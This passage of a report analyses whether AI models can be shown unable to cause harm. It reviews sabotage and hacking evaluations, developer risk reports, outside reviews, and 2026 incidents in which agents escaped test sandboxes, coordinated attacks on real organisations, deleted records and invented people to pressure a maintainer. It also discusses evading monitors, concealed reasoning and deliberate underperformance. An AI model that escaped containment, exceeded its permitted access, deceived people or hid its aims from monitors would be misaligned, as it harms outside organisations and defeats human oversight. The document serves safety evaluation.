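Suppose non-experts solve 10 per cent of the tasks and apprentices solve 35 per cent. If the model raises non-experts to 20 per cent, their score has doubled but is still below the apprentices' score, so the inability claim holds. If apprentices had solved only 18 per cent, the same result would make the claim fail. The baseline therefore matters as much as the model's own score, and it is hard to measure well. Goemans and colleagues note that volunteers may not have the motivation of real attackers or face the same practical constraints. The tiers also measure skill, not volume, so a model that let non-experts launch a thousand times as many simple attacks could stay below every threshold.

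The template would need to change before it could serve as a harm inability argument about scheming, because it is mainly about help to human attackers. Goemans and colleagues leave AI systems that act by themselves to later work. The claim in the third row would have to be that the model alone could not find and exploit such flaws. The most relevant tests would then be those in which the model works without a person, and the bar would have to be based on the scores of people who could carry out the attack themselves. Even then the comparison would be loose. A person who scores as low as the model may be harmless partly because they get tired or give up, whereas a model can keep trying.

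The branch on new kinds of attack is a bigger problem because nobody can design a proxy task for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template instead relies on watching for such attacks after release, updating the safety case and taking the system offline if necessary. A harm inability argument cannot use these safeguards, so it would need another reason to think the model could not invent a new kind of attack, such as poor results on much easier hacking tasks.

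### Combining the results

Goemans and colleagues keep numbers out of their top claim because they think nobody can yet estimate the overall risk reliably. Balesni and colleagues describe a procedure that ends with a probability, so the developer has to turn test scores into success rates and then combine them.

Somebody has to estimate how a model's score on a test task relates to the chance of success at the real step, because the score doesn't measure that chance directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives instructions for doing this. The estimator imagines a model that can consistently solve a particular test task but no harder one, then estimates how often a given type of attacker with access to that model would succeed at one step of an attack. They also give the lowest and highest plausible rates. The result is still a judgement, but the range lets a reader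 see how uncertain it is.

For the replication example, suppose that the estimated success rates are 0.6 for renting a server, 0.3 for earning the money and 0.2 for getting a working copy to run. The model needs all three. If they are independent, meaning that success at one step makes success at the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing the whole act in one attempt is:

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

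This is less than 4 per cent, but independence is a strong assumption. All three steps might depend on one underlying skill, such as keeping track of a long task. Whenever the model could get a copy running, it would then also manage the two easier steps, so it would complete the whole act in 20 per cent of attempts, more than five times the first estimate. The success rates for the separate steps are the same in both cases, so testing the steps separately cannot show which estimate is right. A cautious developer could use 20 per cent, because the whole act can't succeed more often than its hardest step.

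This ceiling applies only to one route. Suppose the model could also persuade a person to set up the copy for it, with a success rate of 0.05 that is independent of the first route. The chance that at least one route works is:

1 − (1 − 0.036) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.084

Including an unpromising alternative has more than doubled the total. Leaving a route off the graph amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so every route the developer overlooks makes the model look safer than it is.

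A shared skill can also make the combined figure rise quickly from one model to the next. If a new model is better at long tasks in general, the three rates might become 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. No rate would have more than tripled, but their product would have risen more than tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.378. A developer who watched only the combined figure would have had little warning of the jump.

The number of attempts also matters. A model with a 3.6 per cent chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 19 independent attempts. Its chances improve further if it can keep its progress after a failure. With the original three rates, a model that keeps its progress needs about 10 tries at individual steps, on average, to finish, compared with about 49 if it has to start over after every failure.

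Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied this effect in models that fail every test. They reanalysed results from Phuong and colleagues (2024), who had divided a task into four milestones and started the model from a prepared position at each one. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in a single trial was below 1 in 2,700.

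The reanalysis used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts a model could make while the developer remained 97.5 per cent confident that its chance of completion was at most 1 per cent. The limit is 185 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. An agent that can save its files and resume work later is closer to the second case, so the original results offer little reassurance about it.

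Ten failures in a row are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model that succeeds 31 per cent of the time at a milestone would still fail ten times running in about one case out of forty. The combined probability is so small because the calculation multiplies four uncertain rates, which is valid only if no hidden factor connects them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that if one such factor decides every attempt, the chance of passing two milestones is the same as the chance of passing one. Their calculation also assumes that the model has no other route to the goal, and that the prepared starting positions are no harder than the ones the model would reach by itself. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

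Uncertainty about the safety case compounds in a similar way. In their work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues took the small part of the cyber template about detecting new attacks and taking the system offline within a week, and expanded it into an argument with seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The same multiplication that makes an attack with many steps look less likely to cause harm also makes the conclusion of a safety case with many claims look less certain.

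These confidence figures also depend on an assumption of independence. They can penalise careful work, because a developer who states more assumptions gets a lower total. The method's creators recommend using it to compare arguments and find their weak points, and they put little trust in the absolute numbers.

### A test of the whole act

Developers can avoid much of this arithmetic if they can safely simulate the harmful act from beginning to end. Balesni and colleagues do this for their hypothetical data-preparing agent, whose safety came to depend on monitoring. The agent can do work by itself that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. One of its jobs is to produce examples for training another model to convert a partner company's invoices into spreadsheets. The developer worries that the agent could corrupt these examples so that the finished model misdirects payments. The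 agent can run code in an isolated environment and has access to the company's internal code and messages, but not unrestricted internet access.

The developer begins with a broad set of tests for harmful abilities, including sabotage. It fine-tunes the model on a random half of the tests and evaluates it on the other half, so that a low score is less likely to reflect poor preparation or deliberate underperformance. It also checks whether the model could resist this training and concludes that it probably could not. The model then passes many of the tests, including some on data poisoning.

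An agent that passes these tests might still be unable to corrupt the data in this particular job, so the developer also runs the simulation, in which the agent succeeds about half the time.

The simulation includes every step of the attack, so its result already reflects how the steps affect one another, and nobody has to estimate this separately. It covers only one attack, so if the agent had failed every time, the developer would still have had to rule out other ways of corrupting the data. But one workable attack is enough to refute an inability claim. The agent would also produce many datasets while in use. If it had an independent 50 per cent chance of success with each, it would succeed at least once in five attempts about 97 per cent of the time.

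## Could a model sabotage the organisation that uses it?

An agent commits sabotage if it corrupts the training data it is supposed to prepare. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, defines sabotage as a model using powerful access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model does this without anyone directing it towards harm.

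Inability is harder to show for sabotage than for most other harms because the organisation has already given the model the access it would need. A model attacking a company from outside would first have to get into its network, and a tester can check whether it could. A coding agent already has permission to change the company's code. The best evidence of inability is a model's failure at an easy task that the harm requires, and sabotage has few such tasks. For example, a model can't poison a dataset unless it can write a plausible one, but no company would give the job to a model that couldn't do that.

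Harm from sabotage is also delayed, so testers can check whether a model is able to plant an error in safety research but cannot follow the error through to a disaster. As a result, nobody knows how skilled the sabotage would have to be. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) criticises Anthropic for not explaining how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to undermine a safety project or poison training data. METR thought the systems of the time could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions, which is the condition under which a harm inability argument has to hold.

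METR also thought Anthropic had focused on how well a model could run experiments and write code, and had given too little attention to the model's influence over what a team works on. A model may not need much technical skill to persuade researchers to spend a year on an unpromising idea.

### Doing damage and hiding it

Sabotage can require the ability to make a harmful change and the ability to keep people from noticing it. A harm inability argument is mainly about the ability to make the change, because it assumes that nobody is looking for sabotage. But some concealment is still necessary. Corrupted data do damage only if someone trains a model on them, and a researcher who opened a file full of nonsense would throw it away. The change therefore has to go unnoticed during ordinary use, but it doesn't have to escape a search by people or software looking for sabotage.

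Many published tests measure both abilities at once. The model succeeds only if it completes the harmful task and a monitor fails to notice:

P(undetected sabotage) = P(completes the task) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model completes it)

A score of 18 per cent could come from a weak model that completes 20 per cent of the tasks and escapes notice 90 per cent of the time, or from a skilled model that completes 90 per cent of the tasks and escapes notice 20 per cent of the time. The weak model's developer has the beginnings of a harm inability argument, but the skilled model's developer has to rely on the monitor.

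Other experiments test whether models commit sabotage without being told to. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models, working as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These results are about propensity, so they do not count against a harm inability argument, but they make its assumption that a model would try to cause harm seem less far-fetched.

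### How testers measure sabotage

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton et al., 2024) describes four early tests designed at Anthropic. A model had to steer people towards a bad decision, insert bugs into a codebase, hide an ability from testers, or undermine a system that monitored another model, each time without arousing suspicion. After testing Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team concluded that minimal safeguards were enough for now but stronger ones would probably be needed soon. Both models are long out of date, but later tests measure much the same skills.

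SHADE-Arena, a test that Kutasov and colleagues published in 2025, requires an agent to complete an ordinary main task and a harmful side task while another model monitors it. The most successful agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 27 per cent of the time. Given a random harmful transcript and a random harmless one, the best monitor would rate the harmful one as more suspicious about 87 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed much of the agents' failure to difficulty with the long main tasks. Failing for this reason supports an inability claim better than getting caught by the monitor does, but models have since become much better at long tasks.

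In *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, Ward and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could sabotage machine-learning research. They gave agents realistic engineering tasks from an existing benchmark and asked them to sabotage the models they were building, for example by planting a backdoor, or to deliberately underperform. The agents made meaningful progress on the sabotage and could lower their performance to a level the researchers specified. Monitors were good at catching sabotaged code but had more trouble detecting deliberate underperformance.

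One likely reason is that a planted flaw leaves something in the code for a reviewer to find, whereas deliberately poor work looks like ordinary poor work. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it instructed a Claude model to behave oddly in ten ways and had an automated auditor look for the behaviour. The auditor caught seven of the ten. One it missed was quietly holding back on research, which a reviewer could mistake for a lack of ability.

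### Claude Opus 4 and the pilot report

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. This is close to a harm inability claim. Anthropic also claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when instructed to, which is reassuring only if somebody is checking what the model does.

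The evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable included very basic mistakes. It sometimes got two-digit sums wrong, tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up, and wrote code that called nonexistent functions. METR agreed that the model was unreliable, but thought an expensive set-up, such as running it a thousand times and taking the most common answer, might let it do hour-long software tasks reliably. METR did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, because sabotage would probably require much greater general ability.

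Anthropic ran three tests of concealment. In SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning its side task when it wrote out its reasoning. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at hiding it, so a newer and generally stronger model is not always better at concealment. In a second test, Opus 4 had to do machine-learning research badly without a weaker monitor noticing. Usually, either the sabotage was so obvious that the monitor would catch it often enough, or the work was still good enough to be useful. The third test, Subversion Strategy, required the model to misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did very badly in the versions most like real use, but was somewhat competent when it could easily tell monitored cases from unmonitored ones.

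Anthropic was not highly confident in its elicitation (bringing out a model's best performance) and thought better instructions might noticeably raise the scores. It also acknowledged that its evidence was more reassuring about long, complex plans than about single acts. Of the report's nine routes to catastrophe, it was least able to rule out a model leaking the company's secrets, though this was also the route furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

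METR disagreed mainly about concealment. Anthropic had reasoned that a model would need a strategy to hide dangerous goals, and that Opus 4 could not work out an effective one without writing down its reasoning, where monitors could see it. METR replied that a model might not need a strategy to hide a goal. Training could teach it not to mention certain things, much as a person learns not to swear in front of children. In theory, Opus 4 could then do a good deal of what METR called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests exposing it.

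METR had some reason to take this possibility seriously. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR still considered the possibility unlikely, given how earlier models had behaved and how limited Opus 4 was, and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

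Neither side claims that Opus 4 would have been harmless if unmonitored. Bowman (2025), who led the pilot, reported in a talk about it, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Bowman also found the usual division into arguments from capability, alignment and control inadequate for current models.

### Claude Opus 4.6

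Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at hidden side tasks. In SHADE-Arena it succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, and 16 per cent when the model could not write any reasoning. Anthropic found the improvement concerning, but argued that a model with a real hidden goal and this level of skill at concealment would be overwhelmingly likely to give itself away.

This makes sense if the model tries repeatedly under observation. Suppose attempts are independent and every failure exposes the model. The chance of three undetected successes in a row is then 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.6 per cent. But if nobody is watching, the model can fail without consequences and try again. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because some of the failures in the test were side tasks that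 the model completed but the monitor caught, and these would have succeeded without a monitor. The same score can therefore support an argument that relies on monitoring and count against a harm inability argument.

Anthropic acknowledged that the score was not strong evidence, partly because nobody had measured how well people do at the same tasks, so there was no clear threshold for concern. Its testers had tried several sets of instructions but had not fine-tuned the model for the task, and the model might have done better in other circumstances. Anthropic had no confidence in the value of the Subversion Strategy results, because the attempt to bring out the model's ability had so clearly failed.

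The score was also doubtful. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had privately acknowledged methodological problems with its SHADE-Arena experiments, and that Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at concealment, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. It also expected that extra training could raise the score.

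METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk but disputed several of the arguments behind it.

| Question | Anthropic | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Could Opus 4.6 hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests? | Very unlikely | Uncertain, because the evidence does not add up to strong support |
| Could it plan sabotage without writing down its reasoning? | Its ability is limited. Rewording its written reasoning did not hurt its performance in maths, so the text probably contained no hidden code | Maths is a poor guide, since simpler decisions, such as whether to cheat, may benefit more from hidden reasoning. Anthropic had not measured the ability directly with full elicitation |
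| How much could it do by itself? | None of 16 staff surveyed thought that better tools could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months | Five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up that may have put pressure on them |
| How high is the risk of catastrophe? | Very low but not negligible | Agrees, but would be less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident |

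The disagreement about the survey matters most for harm inability because it concerns the upper limit of what the model could do. METR regarded such a limit as critical and thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence of one. It argued that a survey of 16 people would not reliably catch an emerging ability, and that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. METR believed it was still possible to design tests that would establish a limit.

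METR also had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, could sometimes competently evade monitoring when it was not writing out its reasoning. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 for this but expected it to succeed too. Weeks of public use without an incident are some evidence of what the model tends to do under normal conditions, but little evidence of what it could do if it tried.

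### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic had largely stopped arguing that its best model lacked the ability to do damage. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview accepts that the model might be able to do every task needed for the sabotage routes the company was considering, if it had enough computing power, was not monitored, and could retry after failing. A developer claiming harm inability would have to show that the model could not do these tasks under much the same conditions.

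Anthropic also acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions involved, and that limits on its access alone did not rule out any of the routes. Anthropic therefore cannot make the deployment-limited version of the argument either, at least for the model's use inside the company. None of this proves that Mythos Preview could have caused a catastrophe, but the burden is on the developer to prove that it could not.

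The company argued instead that the model could not do these tasks covertly and without practice. It divided the necessary skills into three: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, keeping a secret, and choosing the right moment to act.

Anthropic's main evidence on reasoning was that Mythos Preview did much better at maths and software when it wrote out its steps. If sabotage is similarly complex, the model should be worse at it when it has to reason without writing out its steps. Anthropic acknowledged that some forms of sabotage, such as subtly doing poor work, may not require many steps.

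The evidence on how well Mythos Preview keeps secrets was mixed. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, its rate of undetected success was about 3.8 per cent, up from about zero for earlier models. Opus 4.6 had previously been reported at 18 per cent, but the new baseline of about zero suggests that the two sets of figures are not comparable, so they do not show that Mythos Preview was worse at concealment. METR had already disclosed the problems with the earlier set. On a private test that Anthropic considered closer to its own everyday use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than the earlier Opus model, depending on the setting. In a third test, another AI system tried to get the model to reveal a password over a long conversation. None of the recent models could keep the password reliably, though Opus 4.6 did best.

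To test the model's judgement, Anthropic instructed it to attempt a side task only when it was confident of success. The most effective instructions led it to attempt just one SHADE-Arena task, on which it succeeded undetected about 35 per cent of the time. The same instructions lowered its success rate on the private test, so the improvement may have been a coincidence. Mythos Preview was also worse than its predecessors at taking an action at a specified low rate, a skill a model would need in order to misbehave too rarely for testers to notice.

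Anthropic concluded that it had "moderately strong evidence" that the model could not reliably perform complex covert tasks. The tests may have underestimated the model. None of them used the actual tasks involved in sabotage, such as covertly undermining safety research. The testers also had to put the secret in the model's instructions, and it may be harder for a model to avoid mentioning something it has just read than to conceal a goal it acquired in training. Anthropic improved the instructions for SHADE-Arena and tried a version of the model trained to refuse fewer harmful requests, but neither significantly increased how often the model succeeded undetected. It did not fine-tune the model for the task, because training it directly against a monitor could produce an unrealistically high score. Anthropic thought it would learn more by training a model to have a hidden goal and then observing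 it during ordinary work.

METR's concern about instinctual reasoning also became harder to dismiss. Anthropic disclosed that in about 8 per cent of training episodes, a technical error had given the software that scored the model access to its written reasoning. The model may therefore have learned to write reasoning that earned a better score, which could have affected its ability to keep secrets. Anthropic did not know whether the error had made a significant difference. The error had also affected Opus 4.6.

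### The covert-capability claim

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally, centred on the models' ability to act unnoticed. The first claim in its argument about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary on the report, quotes Anthropic's definition of covert capabilities as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to evaluate its models and limit their behaviour. The commentary treats this claim as the most important in the argument because so many of the others depend on it. Anthropic has not seen its models pursuing dangerous goals across many situations and counts this as evidence that they have none, but that inference works only if the models could not have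 hidden such goals.

How much a developer should be reassured by finding nothing depends on how likely its checks were to expose a dangerous model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has dangerous goals, then investigates and finds nothing. If its checks would have exposed such a model 95 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the model is good at concealment and the checks would have exposed it only 20 per cent of the time, the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent, roughly 15 times as high as in the first case.

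The claim therefore supports Anthropic's arguments about alignment and control, but it would not establish harm inability even if it were certainly true. Anthropic's argument about reversible harms, for example, is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many of them would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and respond in time. Without the monitoring, this argument would fail however bad the model was at concealment.

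One part of the August report resembles a harm inability argument. It concerns models that are dangerous only in particular situations. According to the report, such a model would have to get so many steps right to cause a catastrophe that current models are not capable enough. The commentary describes this as more of a heuristic than an argument, and the heuristic is unreliable if the steps depend on a shared skill.

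One limitation Anthropic lists for its case is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company became less confident that seriously misaligned behaviour would be easy to spot, according to the commentary. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again cited "increased uncertainty" following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

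Outside scrutiny of this part of the report was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic gave them only its internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not independently check the experiments behind its claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

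## Could a model carry out a catastrophic cyberattack by itself?

An inability argument suits cyberattacks better than sabotage, because a model attacking someone else's network has to break in first, while a model sabotaging its own company already has the access it needs. Breaking in takes particular skills that testers can check for safely. For several years the argument was easy to make because models struggled even with beginners' exercises. The strongest models of late 2026 pass most of the tests that earlier models failed, and some models broke into real organisations during the year. It is much less clear that any of them could turn a break-in into a catastrophe.

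### What each kind of test can rule out

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its hacking tests harder as models have improved. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how AISI first questioned chatbots, then gave models capture-the-flag challenges, and later had them carry out simulated attacks on whole networks. Other testers use real software, in tests that are harder than the challenges but easier than the simulations.

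| Test | What the model has to do | What failure suggests | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Explain how networks, flaws and attacks work | The model could not plan an attack without looking things up | Carrying anything out |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Find a hidden string in a system built for the exercise | The model lacks a skill that many attacks need | Combining skills over a long operation |
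| Real software | Find flaws in widely used programs, or write code that takes advantage of them | The model could not break into up-to-date systems by technical means alone | Moving through a network after getting in |
| Cyber ranges | Complete a whole attack on a simulated network | The model could not run a long attack without help | Defenders who respond, and real consequences |

Failing the knowledge questions is the strongest evidence of inability, for the same reason that easy proxy tasks are best. A model that cannot explain a common security flaw is very unlikely to exploit one. But current models know a great deal about computer security, so these questions no longer help show that a model couldn't carry out an attack.

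A model's failure to find new flaws in real software doesn't show that it can't carry out an attack, because it may still be able to exploit an old flaw that the victim hasn't fixed or trick an employee into handing over a password. Such a model might be dangerous to a badly run hospital even if it is harmless to a well-run bank.

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. On such a long task, the number of completed attacks can be a misleading measure of progress. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of success at each step would finish only about 3 per cent of its attempts, while one with a 99 per cent chance would finish about 72 per cent. If a developer reports only that its model never finished, its next model could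 easily get a very different result, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide to the margin of safety.

### How well the strongest models do

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 and never finished.

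Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was unable to attack such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The warning was justified. By June, AISI had reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

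AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no defenders trying to throw the model out, lacked common defensive software, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. However, AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, so more computing power would probably improve its results.

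Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and separated two skills that attackers need: finding flaws in software and exploiting them. Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it to make a program do something its owner did not allow. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic was most worried that the model could also combine its exploits into complete attacks.

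The improvement in finding flaws was harder to establish. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to people searching for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

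This uncertainty is little help to a developer claiming inability, because the claim depends on how good a model is, not on how much better it is than the last one. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, and that its predecessors were already very good. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* makes a similar point, noting that monthly security fixes to Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April.

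Later models are even stronger. CyScenarioBench, a test from the security company Irregular, requires a model to complete whole attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 0 per cent for Google's older Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November and was better still at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

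Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 to the public. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The case for selling Fable to the public therefore depends on those safeguards, since its underlying model has the same hacking ability as the restricted Mythos.

OpenAI gave up its own inability claim in two stages. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. This was enough to defeat an inability claim, because the developer has the burden of proof. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further and said that the model had reached the threshold. A model does so if it meets either of two conditions:

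- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some answers were in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on the new version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests directed by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection against attack, and turned those flaws into working exploits.

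This result undercuts one of the more reassuring findings about Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking chapter in that model's system card, reports that the model could not find a new way to exploit a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. A developer who based an inability claim on this failure in April would have faced a counterexample from another company's model within five months.

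Astra's lower score on another test, ExploitGym, may understate its ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4 per cent, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws it includes can be exploited in the way the test requires. If OpenAI used the full set, Astra solved roughly two-thirds of the tasks that could be solved. Failing an impossible task is not evidence of inability, so a developer who counted such failures would overstate its margin of safety.

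### The break-ins of 2026

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems without anyone guiding them. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) might earlier have supported a claim that a model could not carry out an attack alone, because it reported in May that early users still had to step in to get the most out of Mythos-like models.

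The largest attack began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had impossible tasks, and some of these looked for ways to cheat. Anthropic's account of OpenAI's disclosure says that the models got out of their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that one agent had set up a message board, that about 1,200 agents used it, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack started on 11 July, and by that afternoon the agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and were moving further into its systems. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

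The most important finding for an inability argument is probably how much the agents gained by working together. They divided up the work and shared tools, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. METR thought that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones, even if it ran for a long time. Most published ranges test one agent at a time, so a failure there may be weak evidence of what several hundred agents could do.

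Factors other than the agents' ability also limited the attack. A large share of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. The agents were trying to find out how their test was scored, which gave them no reason to do lasting damage. METR did not investigate how much of Hugging Face the agents had compromised.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. All four happened during hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

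Anthropic reports that in each of the seven runs, a single model worked for 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained from one of them to reach a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

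AISI had a similar incident in late July. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that these came from nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

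### Ability and propensity in the incidents

The Anthropic and OpenAI incidents show that current models can break into real organisations, and a single success is enough to show this. The AISI incident shows less because the most serious attempts in it failed, but it does show that a model can research its targets and keep deceiving them without instructions to do so.

The rates in these reports mostly measure propensity. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21 per cent of its AISI runs, but that is not its chance of succeeding at an attack. A model that stayed within the rules every time might be equally capable. For example, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra is a much better hacker.

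Anthropic found a similar pattern when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which is at least as good at hacking. The newer model behaved better, but its lower rate can't support a harm inability argument, which must hold even if the model tries to cause harm.

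Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the explanation, but after further experiments concluded that the model had been reckless and biased in how it read the evidence. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This matters a great deal for judging the model's alignment but has no bearing on its ability, since the security company's database was real whatever the model believed.

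AISI and Anthropic both note that the models ran without the safeguards on public products. Anthropic calculates that Fable 5's filters would have blocked its three main incidents. That is evidence for a harm control argument, but tests without the filters are closer to the conditions of a harm inability argument.

A harm inability argument leaves out the developer's safeguards, but it can count resistance from the rest of the world as part of the difficulty of the task. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code, for example, worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic, and would still have been there if the model had been running on a stolen server. The argument can't count the alarm in AISI's own systems that led staff to stop the runs within an hour.

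### From a break-in to a catastrophe

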